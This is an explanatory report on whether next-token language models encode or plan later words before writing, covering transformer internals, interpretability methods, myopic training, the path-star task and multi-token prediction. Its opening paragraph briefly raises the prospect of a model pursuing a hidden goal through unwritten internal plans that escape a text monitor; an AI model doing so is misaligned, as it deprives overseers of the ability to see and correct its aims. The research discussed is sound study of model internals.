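# Does next-token prediction limit what a language model can plan? Evidence on what is encoded before the first output token

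## How a language model writes an answer, and what planning one would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives the probability of every possible next piece of text. A chatbot built on such a model writes its replies one piece at a time, and many people have concluded from this that the model cannot hold any part of an answer before it begins to write. Since at least 2023, researchers have been testing that conclusion by examining and altering the numbers inside a model after it has processed the question but before it has written anything. The question also matters in practice because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model able to plan without writing the plan down could work towards a hidden goal while whoever monitors its text notices nothing wrong.

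### From the prompt to the first word

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands. "Dog" is probably one token, and a rare surname might take four or five. The prompt is the user's text plus any instructions the developer has added.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the standard architecture according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, an attention step brings in information from other positions in the text, and then a small network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron), processes each position separately. Both add their results to the existing vector instead of replacing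 it. The vector at one position after one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. One run from tokens to probabilities is called a forward pass.

Attention is the only step that moves information between positions, so it determines what information is available to later words. At each layer, the model computes a query, a key and a value from the hidden state at every position. It then compares each position's query with the keys and adds a blend of the values to that position's hidden state, weighted by how well each key matched. In a model that writes from left to right, a mask limits the comparison to the position itself and earlier ones, so information can move from the first nine tokens to the tenth but not back.

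The network outputs only probabilities. A simple program outside it then picks a token, either the most probable one (greedy decoding) or a random one, with more probable tokens picked more often (sampling). The program appends the token to the text and runs the model again, until it picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Under sampling, the same prompt can lead to quite different replies, even though the hidden states at the end of the prompt are identical. Those states can therefore at most make one reply more likely than the others, though possibly much more likely.

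How much of the work is finished by the time the first token appears? *PrefillShare* (2026), a paper on serving several models efficiently, sets this out in two equations. In the phase that engineers call prefill, the model $F$ processes the whole prompt $X$, which has $n$ tokens:

$$(y_1, C_n) = F(X, \emptyset)$$

Here $y_1$ is the first output token and $C_n$ is the cache, a store of the keys and values from every layer at every position of the prompt. (The empty set means that no cache existed beforehand.) For each later token $y_t$, in the phase called decode, the model runs again:

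$$(y_t, \Delta C_t) = F(y_{t-1}, C_{n+t-2})$$

This pass takes only the latest token and the cache as input, and adds one more position's keys and values, $\Delta C_t$, to the cache. So the pass that produces the first output token also computes everything that later passes will use from the prompt.

*From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of how engineers manage the cache, gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters that stores roughly 320 KiB per token, or about 40 GiB for a prompt of 128K tokens. By comparison, identifying a token in a vocabulary of 128,000 entries takes 17 bits.

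Because of the mask, the hidden states at the prompt's positions cannot change as the reply grows. Whatever the model computed at the last position of the prompt is still there five hundred tokens later, and in an ordinary transformer every later position can attend to it. People sometimes say that a language model has no memory beyond the text. This is true in the sense that the same text always produces the same cache, give or take rounding, but it does not mean that the model must work everything out afresh at each word.

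The order of the layers places one restriction on what later positions can read. At layer 21, a later position reads keys and values computed from the earlier position's layer-20 output. Information that first appears in the prompt-end state (the hidden states at the last position of the prompt) after layer 20 can therefore reach later positions only from layer 21 upwards. Information that appears only after the final layer can reach them only through the output token. To be useful for later words, a plan must exist some way below the top layer, which is one reason researchers examine prompt-end states layer by layer.

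### What "merely predicts the next token" can mean

The claim that a language model "merely predicts the next token" can be about its training objective, its output, or its internal computation, and people often treat evidence for one of these claims as evidence for another. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), a philosophy paper about arguments that language models have no mental states, makes a similar distinction between arguments that appeal to a model's training and those that appeal to its mechanism.

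The slogan is true of one stage of training. In pretraining, the model processes real text and an algorithm adjusts its weights to give the actual next token a higher probability. Kelsey Piper, in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), describes a model that has only been pretrained as nothing like a current chatbot, because in ordinary text a question is usually not followed by its answer. Developers then train the model further on example answers and on ratings of its own replies. The blogger Downes (2026), in *"Next-token predictor" is the wrong mental model for LLMs*, relays Garrin McGoldrick's comparison of this with two chess programs. One predicts the move that a grandmaster would most likely play. The other picks the move with the best chance of winning, and has learnt partly from games that it generated itself. Both output a next move, but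 "next-move predictor" would be a poor description of the second program.

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make a related argument about function in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (this is a different Downes, a philosopher in Utah). Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its manufacturer started to refine it as one. In their view, WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people lubricate hinges with it, because its makers have not reworked the basic product for that use. They think language models are like Play-Doh, because developers keep tuning them to answer questions and give advice, and so these tasks have become part of the models' function.

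Developers choose which outputs to reward, but as *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out, we can infer little from the objective about how a model fulfils the task. A model tuned on whole answers might still compute nothing beyond the next word, and a model with only pretraining might carry information about much later words if next-token training happens to favour that.

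As a claim about output, the slogan is simply correct for models of the standard kind. Murray Shanahan, whom Grzankowski and colleagues quote as a proponent of the "just next token" view, calls it "an engineering fact". *PrefillShare* gives the formula for a reply $Y$ of $T$ tokens, where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$:

$$P(Y|X) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})$$

The right-hand side multiplies together the probability of each token given everything before it. This is the chain rule of probability, which holds for any process that produces text. One machine might toss a coin to choose between "It is an owl" and "It is a robin", then write out the chosen sentence word by word. Another might write "It is" and only then toss the coin to choose between "an owl" and "a robin". The next-word probabilities are the same for both machines at every step: 1 for "It" and "is", one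 half each for "an" and "a", then 1 for the last word. Only the first machine chooses its answer before writing the first word, but the output alone cannot show which machine produced it.

The remaining claim is that a model's internal computation represents nothing beyond the next token. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, came close to making this claim in March 2024. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, he contrasts people, who "plan our answer before we produce it", with language models, which "spit out one token after the other without planning the answer". He compares the models to a person absorbed in a task who answers an easy question automatically. LeCun does not quite say that the hidden states contain nothing about later words, but his remark would be hard to maintain if they contained the answer and the model used it.

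In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a February 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that calling a language model just a next-token predictor confuses how it was trained with how it computes. Evolution shaped human brains for survival and reproduction, yet a person doing a sum is not thinking about sex. Next-token training likewise shaped the network, but the computation inside can be of any kind that happened to work. Alexander's main evidence is a study by the AI company Anthropic of how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents the number of characters so far as a position along a helix in a six-dimensional space, which is certainly not a table of word frequencies. But as Alexander says, a line break is itself a next token, so the study leaves open whether the model represents anything further ahead.

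Part of Grzankowski and colleagues' case has the same gap. They argue that attention brings in many earlier tokens and the relations among them, and that a model has therefore learnt the structure of whole sentences. That may well be so, but attention draws only on earlier tokens, so it doesn't show that the model plans later ones. A LessWrong post, *next token prediction is a misleading term*, points to more relevant evidence from studies that find a concept active inside a model long before the model outputs any related token, such as Anthropic's work on rhyming poems.

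Settling whether a language model plans its answer takes measurements. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) uses the name "Redescription Fallacy" for the common mistake of arguing that a system cannot have some capacity because its operation can also be described in humbler terms, such as next-token prediction. It argues that facts about architecture, objective and training data are often not enough to decide such questions, and that one has to look at what happens inside trained models.

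### Reading and altering hidden states

Four methods do most of the work, and they license different conclusions.

A probe is a small separate model, often a linear one, that predicts some property from hidden states. For example, to test whether prompt-end states encode the length of the coming reply, a researcher collects those states for several thousand prompts, has the model answer each prompt, and trains the probe to predict the reply's length from the state. The researcher then tests the probe on prompts that were not used in training. Success shows that the information can be read from the states, but the prompt's text alone may be enough to predict the length, as with a request for a haiku. A careful study therefore compares the probe with a predictor that gets only the text. Success also does not show that the model uses the information. Hanna and Ameisen cite earlier findings that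 probes can decode information that plays no part in the model's own processing. Failure is ambiguous too, because the information might be present in a form too complex for a small probe to decode.

Activation patching tests whether a model uses the information in a hidden state. A researcher runs the model on two prompts, such as "The capital of Texas is" and "The capital of France is", and copies the hidden state at "France" after a chosen layer into the matching position in the Texas run. If the model now writes "Paris", something in that state controls the answer, but the test doesn't show what. The state might already contain "Paris", or it might contain only "France", from which the model retrieves the capital later. If the patch has no effect, that is also only weak evidence that the information is unused, since other positions may hold the same information.

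A steering vector narrows the change to one property. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, build theirs by averaging. They take the hidden states at one position near the end of the prompt for a set of prompts of category $C_1$, such as lines of verse that rhyme with "sick", and for a set of category $C_2$, such as lines that rhyme with "pain". The vector is the difference between the two averages, times a constant:

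$$s = m\,(\bar{x}_{C_2} - \bar{x}_{C_1})$$

with $m$ set to 1.5, because slightly exaggerated vectors worked more consistently than exact ones. They then add $s$ to the hidden state of a new prompt of category $C_1$, at a single token position, and let the model write on. Their reasoning is that if the early position held no representation relevant to a word several tokens later, a change there could not alter that word in a predictable way. The weakness of steering is that it can move a hidden state to where ordinary text would never put it. Pushing a model towards a word is possible in more ways than the model's own way of getting there.

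Transcoder features offer the most detail. A single number in a hidden state usually responds to many unrelated things. A transcoder is an auxiliary network, trained to imitate one MLP of the model by way of a much more legible code. From the MLP's input $h$ it computes

$$z = f(W_{enc}h + b_{enc})$$

and from $z$ it reconstructs the MLP's output as $W_{dec}z + b_{dec}$, where $f$ is a fixed function and training sets the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Training also keeps almost all the entries of $z$ at zero for any given input. Each entry is a feature, and ideally stands for one concept. Researchers label a feature by the texts that activate it most and by the output tokens that it directly promotes. They can then draw a circuit, a graph of which features increase which others on the way to an output token, and check it by setting a feature to zero and watching what the model writes.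 The labels are human judgements, and the circuits that Hanna and Ameisen use take the model's attention patterns as given, so a circuit does not explain why one position attended to another. Cost is a further obstacle. For the more elaborate cross-layer type of transcoder, Maar and colleagues put the training at days on a high-end GPU, even for a model of modest size.

### What would count as a plan

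Many current models write out a chain of thought before their final answer, and it can contain an explicitly stated plan. Maar and colleagues call such planning explicit, and call planning implicit when the plan exists only in hidden states. Explicit plans are not in dispute, but researchers disagree about what it takes to establish an implicit one.

The weakest standard for planning is decodability, which requires only that features of the coming text can be predicted from the model's internal representations. By Hanna and Ameisen's account, Dong and colleagues (2025) had models write stories, trained probes to predict features of the coming text from the models' representations of the prompt, and treated success as planning. Hanna and Ameisen object with the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on the hidden state at the 6 could probably predict many of the later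 numbers, though the model only needs to add two each time. A model that always outputs the same token is an even simpler example. In both cases the probe succeeds because the sequence is regular, and the model doesn't need a plan to produce it.

Hanna and Ameisen's definition of forward planning adds a causal requirement. Given an input of $n$ tokens, the model must have an internal representation of a particular token or concept $t$ that causes it to output $t$ at some position $n + k$, where $k > 1$, so the very next token does not count. Suppose a researcher patches the even-number model so that its hidden state at the 6 becomes the one for 30. The model will then write 32, 34, 36. The patched state caused the 36, but it represented 30, and its effect passed through each number in between. To demonstrate planning, the researcher must therefore show both that altering the state changes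 a later word and that the altered state represented that word, not merely something from which the model would later work it out.

Maar and colleagues use the same term, "forward planning", more loosely. They define it as creating, at earlier positions, representations that encode properties of later tokens, and they include causation only in their definition of successful planning. The two teams' experiments are more alike than their definitions, since both intervene on the model, but what one paper calls forward planning may not count as forward planning in the other.

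Backward planning is a stricter test still, because the representation must also shape the words that lead to the goal word. Hanna and Ameisen illustrate the difference with "The capital of Texas is Austin". At the word "Texas", a model may already have a representation of "Austin", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later. That would satisfy the forward condition, but the model would very likely have written "is" anyway, since predicting that word doesn't require knowing the capital of Texas. By contrast, the natural continuation of "Someone who handles financial records is" is "an accountant". The article depends on the noun, so a representation of "accountant" could make the model write "an" instead of "a". Maar and colleagues also require that the words in between make the goal word more likely.

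Hanna and Ameisen require both conditions because they define planning as reasoning about the steps towards a goal, and a goal that doesn't affect the steps is hardly a plan. That is a fair use of the word, but a model can fail their test and still represent its answer early. Likewise, a person can already have "Austin" in mind when they say the "is" that comes before it. A clear case of forward planning is enough to refute the claim that a model represents nothing beyond the next token.

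LeCun now sets a stricter standard than any of these. In LeCun and Manyika's *Learning Abstractions* (2026), a published conversation, LeCun describes planning as specifying a desired end state and using optimisation to find a sequence of actions that reaches it, with a world model predicting the effect of each action. "There's no search in a pure LLM", LeCun says, and systems that generate many candidates and select the best are no longer pure LLMs. In *AI for the Real World*, LeCun tells Gamble that chain of thought is a very inefficient way to coerce an LLM into something like reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), whom Maar and colleagues cite, argue similarly that a system that spends a constant amount of time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning on its own. Maar and colleagues accept that this applies to implicit planning too, but reply that people plan ahead when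 they speak, even though their general planning abilities are also limited, and that a language model could do something similarly heuristic. It could already encode "accountant", write "an" for that reason, and never have compared "accountant" with any other word. That would count against what LeCun said in 2024, but not against the 2026 statement.

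## Whether training on the next token rewards preparing later ones

If a model encodes "accountant" before it writes "an", it learned to do so in training. Pretraining scores the model only on the probability it gives to each actual next token, but this objective still rewards some preparation for later words. How much depends on the text, the size of the model and seemingly minor details of the training procedure.

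### What a correct next-token probability requires

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole reply is the product of its next-token probabilities. As Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, a next-token predictor can therefore represent any distribution over replies, even that of a writer who plans every sentence to its end. The distribution's conditional probabilities define the predictor, and sampling from it one token at a time reproduces the distribution exactly. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) stresses that this is only one possible factorisation, and one could just as validly start from the last word and work back. The order affects how hard each factor is to compute. A transformer has a fixed number of layers for each token, and the chain rule doesn't guarantee that the computation fits into them or that training will find it.

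Suppose that "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant" with probability 0.7, "a bookkeeper" with probability 0.2 and "a teller" with probability 0.1. With $x$ standing for the prompt, the correct probability of "an" is the total probability of the nouns that take it:

$$p(\text{an} \mid x)=\sum_{w}p(w \mid x)\,\mathbf{1}[w\text{ takes "an"}]=0.7$$

Pretraining scores a prediction by its cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave the token that came next. A model that ignores the upcoming noun and gives "an" a general rate of, say, 0.2 has an average loss of 1.19 at this point. Giving "an" its correct probability of 0.7 lowers the average loss to 0.61. So information about the noun reduces the loss one token before the noun appears.

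Committing to one noun does not lower the loss. A model that settled on "accountant" and gave "an" a probability of 0.99 would have an average loss of 1.39, worse than the model that ignored the noun. Pretraining therefore favours a state that represents each candidate noun with its probability, unless the prompt leaves only one candidate. After "an", the correct probability of "accountant" is 1, and after "a", the other two nouns share the probability two to one. Consistent with this, *Internal Planning in Language Models* finds that models keep information about correct continuations that they do not go on to use.

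This arithmetic shows that training rewards representing the noun early, but it doesn't show that a model does so. A model might learn to put "an" after descriptions of this kind without representing any noun, though a rule that uses the noun would generalize better to new descriptions. Hanna and Ameisen looked for the noun inside models, and their a/an measurements appear later in this report.

### How the loss at a later token reaches an earlier state

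In the accountant example, the noun helps predict the next token. Training can also reward information that is useful only for later tokens, because later positions can attend to earlier ones.

Let $\ell_t$ be the loss on the prediction made at position $t$, and let $L$ be the sum of these losses over the whole text. Let $h_s$ be the hidden state at an earlier position $s$ after some layer. In the next layer, an attention head at position $t$ computes

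$$o_t=\sum_{s\le t}a_{ts}W_V h_s$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to position $s$, and the matrix $W_V$ turns hidden states into values. The prediction at $t$ depends on $o_t$, so $\ell_t$ depends on $h_s$. Differentiating the total loss gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_s}=\frac{\partial \ell_s}{\partial h_s}+\sum_{t>s}\frac{\partial \ell_t}{\partial h_s}$$

The first term is the state's effect on the next token's prediction, and the sum is its effect on all later predictions. Standard training adjusts the weights that produced $h_s$ according to the total, without separating the two parts.

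Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, do the same accounting for the weights. They pretend that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the model's weights $\theta$, and write the gradient as

$$\nabla_\theta L=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

The training signal that encourages preparation comes from the terms with $j>i$, called off-diagonal. A text with 64 positions has 64 direct terms and 2,016 off-diagonal ones, although these counts don't measure the size of the terms. When developers fine-tune a model on example answers, they often compute the loss only on the reply. Every prompt position except the last then has no next-token loss of its own, so training changes what the model computes there only because of its effect on later tokens.

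Next-token training therefore trains each hidden state to help predict later tokens as well as the next one. However, under teacher forcing, the usual method, the model sees the true text up to each position. For the loss at position $t$, it already has the words between $s$ and $t$, so if those words make the later token easy to predict, there is little reward for having prepared it at $s$.

### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

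Earlier researchers had shown that hidden states carry some information about tokens beyond the next one. Wu and colleagues set out two explanations. The pre-caching hypothesis is that the model computes some features at one position because they are likely to be useful later, even though they are irrelevant to the next token. The breadcrumbs hypothesis is that the features that best predict the next token also happen to help predict later ones, and later positions use them.

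To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, they used what they call myopic training. Later positions still read the hidden states of earlier ones, but the gradient from a later loss stops before it reaches those states, so only the direct terms of the double sum remain. Myopic training can still produce breadcrumbs, but it doesn't reward pre-caching. The difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one (the myopia gap) therefore measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss.

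They first built a task on which pre-caching ought to pay. At each position the model receives a random number $x_n$ and a coin toss $z_n$, which comes up 1 with probability $p$, and must output

$$y_n=z_n\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sin(10x_{n-i})+(1-z_n)x_n$$

The model only has to repeat the current number when the toss is 0, but when it is 1 the model has to output the sum of the sines of the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a two-layer transformer, but it can compute one sine at each position and add them up later. The sine of $x_n$ is not needed for $y_n$, so computing it at position $n$ only helps with later outputs.

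With $p$ at 0.3, the ordinary model reached a normalised error of 0.003 and the myopic model 1.03, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. Linear probes found the sine of the current number in the ordinary model's first-layer states. At $p=0.01$, a given sine has a 90% chance of never being needed, yet the ordinary model still computed it, and its error was 0.096 against 1.10. These results show that next-token-style training can produce deliberate preparation, but not how often ordinary language requires it.

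For language, Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. The ordinary model had a loss of 3.28, the myopic model 3.40, and a third model that could not read earlier positions 5.33. Models could thus get most of the benefit of context without pre-caching. In a further run, each position was trained only to predict its own next token, while reading earlier states from a frozen copy of the ordinary model. This lowered the loss to 3.26, so the ordinary model was giving up very little accuracy on the next token to help predict later ones. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what happens in a model of this size.

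However, the gap grew with scale when the researchers continued training Pythia models, a family of open models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, with both ordinary and myopic training. From 70 million parameters upwards, myopic training hurt the larger models more. They also found a gap on multiplication. But the Pythia models started from ordinary pretrained checkpoints, so the experiment measures the effect of removing an incentive that had already shaped them. The passages were also only 64 tokens long, which leaves little room for preparation to help, and 2.8 billion parameters is small by 2026 standards.

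Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe a way for such features to arise that the earlier work had left out. A transformer uses the same weights at every position. If a feature helps predict the next token at position 40, training will teach the model to compute it, and the same weights will also compute it at position 12, where it may not be useful yet. They call this circuit sharing. They write every gradient as the sum of a direct, a pre-cached and a shared part.

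Rofin and colleagues tried this on a small transformer trained on move lists from the board game Othello. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, but probes can still recover their state, though less well than for squares that do. The researchers tracked each part of the gradient through training to estimate how much it had contributed. For the irrelevant squares, the direct contribution was indistinguishable from zero (a 95% interval of −4.7 to 2.7), while the pre-cached one was positive (0.6 to 3.1) and the shared one was probably larger still (2.9 to 9.9). So even when a model encodes information with no immediate use, the reason may not be that training rewarded preparation at that position.

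Their language experiment gave a much larger myopia gap than the GPT-2 one. Tiny models trained on simple children's stories had a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. Probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on both kinds of model, so simple syntax does not seem to need pre-caching. Encoding how far into the story a passage came did use pre-caching.

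The two gaps, 0.12 and 0.76, are not comparable because the two teams cut the gradient in different places. Wu and colleagues cut it at the earlier hidden state, so the later loss still trains the key and value matrices applied to that state. Rofin and colleagues cut it after the keys and values, so their myopic models also get less training in making earlier information readable. This probably explains part of the difference between the gaps.

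Rofin and colleagues favor the breadcrumbs explanation for Gemma 2 2B, a real pretrained model. They switched off individual features and compared the effect on the next prediction with the effect on later ones. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead using a single hidden state. If pre-caching explained the model's look-ahead, features that act mainly on later predictions should matter most to these maps, but they mattered less than features that act mainly on the next token. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence that look-ahead comes from similarities between the features that different positions need, rather than from implicit planning.

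That conclusion seems too strong. The maps are averages over all kinds of text, and a plan that exists only at a few points, such as just before an article, would hardly affect them. More importantly, a representation can be both a breadcrumb and a plan. A representation of "accountant" that raises the probability of "an" is useful for the next token, so it counts as a breadcrumb. If it also causes the model to write "accountant" afterwards, it is forward planning as Hanna and Ameisen define it, and its effect on the article is backward planning. Backward planning will often look like a breadcrumb, since the planned word has to influence the words before it. A small myopia gap shows that a model seldom prepares information it has no present use for, but it doesn't show whether the information it does use includes its later words.

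### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan made the best-known case that next-token training can fail to teach planning. They claim that on some tasks training never produces an accurate next-token predictor. They set aside a more common argument, made by LeCun among others, that if each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token reply has a more than 86% chance of containing an error. That argument concerns carrying out a plan. The model might still know the right next token nearly every time, and a program that checks its work and backtracks could then correct the answer.

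The task is to find a path through a graph shaped like a star. Several arms lead out from a start node and never branch or meet. Suppose node 7 is the start, with one arm running 7, 5, 1, 8 and the other 7, 3, 9, 4. The prompt lists the connections in random order (1 to 8, 7 to 3, 5 to 1, 9 to 4, 7 to 5, 3 to 9) and then gives the start, 7, and the goal, 8. The correct answer is 7, 5, 1, 8. Every example has new node numbers and a new order, so memorising answers doesn't help.

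Only the step from 7 to 5 is difficult, since both 5 and 3 follow 7 in the list. The easy way to choose is to work backwards from 8, because only 1 leads to 8, only 5 leads to 1, and only 7 leads to 5. A model that writes from left to right has to do all of this before it writes the 5. *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) likewise argues that in the star task, what looks like a single next-token prediction requires looking ahead along the whole arm.

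Under teacher forcing, the model is given the correct 5 when it learns to predict the 1, so it only has to find the connection that starts with 5. When it learns to predict the 8, it is given the 1. It can therefore predict every node after the first choice with a simple lookup, without using the goal. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unintended cues.

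Once the model learns the shortcut, little training signal is left to teach preparation. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the model's output scores is the predicted probability of each token minus the true one (1 for the actual token, 0 for the rest). When lookup predicts the 1 and the 8 with near certainty, this difference is close to zero, and so are the gradients from those positions, including the off-diagonal terms that encourage preparation. The remaining loss is on the first choice, and it doesn't fall when the model learns only some steps of the backward search. If the search takes five steps and each step could be any of ten operations, there are 100,000 combinations, and nearly all of them predict the first choice no better than chance.

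The experiments support this. The researchers trained a small transformer and Mamba, a model with a different architecture, from scratch, and fine-tuned the pretrained GPT-2 Large, each on 200,000 examples. All three did about as well as picking an arm at random. To check for the shortcut, the researchers supplied a random first node and let the models continue. In the settings where the models had fit the training data, they followed that node's arm 96% to 100% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

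The accuracies of GPT-2 Large, in per cent, show what different changes to the training do. Path length includes the start node.

| Graph | Ordinary training | First choice only | Teacherless | Reversed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, path of 5 | 48.9 | 50.2 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 5 arms, path of 5 | 19.4 | 18.9 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 arms, path of 5 | 10.3 | 10.4 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 arms, path of 5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
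| 2 arms, path of 20 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

In the "first choice only" condition, the model trained only on the difficult node. It still did no better than guessing, so the shortcut was not the only obstacle to learning that node. The later nodes contain information the model needs to learn the difficult one.

Reversing the answer, so that the model writes 8, 1, 5, 7, turns every step into a lookup and removes the need to plan. Teacherless training keeps the original order but replaces the correct earlier nodes in the input with a meaningless filler token, so the model can't use the shortcut and has to predict the whole path from the prompt alone. GPT-2 Large learnt to do this almost perfectly on several graphs. Bachmann and Nagarajan point out that such a model must have computed the entire path, and stored it in its hidden states, before it outputs the first node. This is a good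 demonstration that a standard transformer can prepare a complete answer in advance, though the training objective had to be changed. The method is also fragile. It failed on the largest graphs, and of the models trained from scratch, only the small transformer succeeded, on the easiest graph.

Bachmann and Nagarajan say it is unclear how far this carries over to ordinary text. They conjecture that something similar happens with stories, where the resolution is easy to predict once the backstory is on the page, so a model might never learn that the author had to settle the backstory first. They did not test this on stories, but in their experiment on three-digit addition, teacherless training needed less data than ordinary training, and training on reversed digits needed less still. In a later online *FAQ* answering objections, Nagarajan accepts that the striking failure requires arms that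 do not branch, a structure that language does not resemble. Nagarajan would expect the model to solve the task if the training data mixed short and long paths, because the short ones would teach the steps. Ordinary text is probably closer to this mixed case, since it surely contains dependencies of many lengths, from the "an" before "accountant" to the last page of a novel.

### What later work changed in the task and the objective

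Later work has mostly narrowed the claim. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) finds that models can learn the task in altered settings, even with teacher forcing, and attributes part of the trouble to how the prompt represents the graph. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) traces the failure to excess supervision. It argues that the task is so minimal that a model cannot break it into learnable parts, and that an ordinary left-to-right model can solve it with suitable changes. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) also attributes the difficulty to optimisation, since the networks have enough capacity to represent the solution.

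The most surprising result is in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2025). They used one star graph for all the examples and had the model memorise its connections in both directions during training, instead of listing them in the prompt. They also trained the model to write the path from the centre to the end of an arm, given only the end node. They did this for some of the arms and tested it on the others. The model had never seen those paths whole, and the first step was as hard as before. Yet next-token training succeeded, even on massive graphs, for both a transformer trained from scratch and Mamba.

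Noroozizadeh and colleagues propose that the model gives each node a vector instead of storing the connections as a lookup table. It arranges the vectors so that nodes on the same arm lie near each other, even if they never appeared together in training. Finding the first step then takes one comparison rather than a long chain of lookups. The researchers say they cannot fully explain why training produces this arrangement, and their evidence is limited to symbolic tasks. But a model also knows "accountant" from its weights rather than from the prompt, so for answers of that kind, the original path-star result is weaker evidence against early preparation than it first appeared.

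Other researchers have changed the objective. In multi-token prediction, the model has several output heads, and at each position it must predict the next $k$ tokens from the same hidden state:

$$L^{(k)}=\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}-\ln p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_{\le t})$$

Here $T$ is the length of the text, $x_{\le t}$ is the text up to position $t$, and $p_m$ is the prediction of head $m$. Setting $k=1$ gives ordinary training. The second head has to predict a token without the preceding token as input, so it cannot use the lookup shortcut. After training, the model can run without the extra heads and write one token at a time as usual.

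Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested multi-token training on a star graph with two arms and paths of five nodes. Ordinary training stayed at 50% accuracy however much data they used, while predicting one extra token gave 100% with half a million examples. They then replaced the star with a tree that branches at every node, so that the previous node is no longer enough to identify the next one. Ordinary training now improved with more data and larger models, as one would expect if the shortcut had been the obstacle. Multi-token training still did better in most settings, so removing the shortcut is not its only benefit.

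They also tested two puzzles that they describe as requiring the full solution before the first token. In Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9% with seven-token prediction. In 3-SAT, where it must assign true or false to variables so that every condition in a list holds, accuracy rose from 10.4% to 87.5%.

For a star with a single node between start and end, Huang and colleagues worked out how a two-layer model learns the solution. The second head reads from the first layer and has to predict the end node, which is in the prompt, so the first layer learns to attend to that node. The second layer then only needs to find the node that leads there, which is the right first step. Under ordinary training, the first layer gets no separate signal, and its improvement depends on the second layer's current state. Their proof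 covers only a simplified model, but they report the same backward pattern of attention in an eight-layer transformer on a star with five arms.

Training a model to predict more tokens does not reliably produce planning. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) reports that multi-token training with four heads failed on a star graph with five arms and paths of the same length, while training the model to rank upcoming tokens by how soon they will appear gave perfect accuracy. On Blocksworld, a classic planning problem about stacking blocks, *Understanding and Enhancing the Planning Capability of Language Models via Multi-Token Prediction* (2025) found standard two-token training slightly worse than ordinary training at every data size (76.3% against 77.9% with the most data). A modified version reached 85.7%. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact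 World Models* (2025) found that several multi-token objectives made models markedly worse at predicting the immediate next token. Its own method, which also trains the model to predict its next hidden state, solved close to 100% of path-star problems.

Huang and colleagues note that leading models such as DeepSeek-V3 now use a form of multi-token prediction, so "trained to predict the next token" does not fully describe how some current models are pretrained.

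### Whether a fixed amount of computation rules planning out

Kambhampati and colleagues object that a system which spends constant time on each token cannot be doing principled reasoning. This objection would apply under any training objective. Some planning problems need far more steps as they grow, but a model runs the same layers before the first word of its answer however hard the problem is. It therefore cannot work through every such problem properly before it starts to answer. Any plan it has by then must come from memory or from rules of thumb that sometimes fail.

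The time per token is not strictly constant, because the model attends to every earlier position and so does more work as the text grows. But the number of layers is fixed, which limits how many steps can happen one after another, so the objection holds for problems that need an unbounded number of consecutive steps. Bachmann and Nagarajan cite theoretical work showing that in some formal languages the next token can take more than polynomial time to compute. They reply that this shows only that some tokens need more computation, not that learning from left to right is at fault.

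The bound is also looser than it seems. Following a path back one node at a time takes as many steps as the path has connections, but a network can work on all positions in parallel. One layer can find each node's predecessor, the next can find the predecessor's predecessor, and each further layer can double the distance. In principle, six such layers would cover the path of 20 nodes. Bachmann and Nagarajan mention parallel solutions of this kind as a possible way around their argument. In the experiment with sines by Wu and colleagues, the model fit in more computation another way, by doing part of the work at earlier positions and storing the results where later positions could read them.

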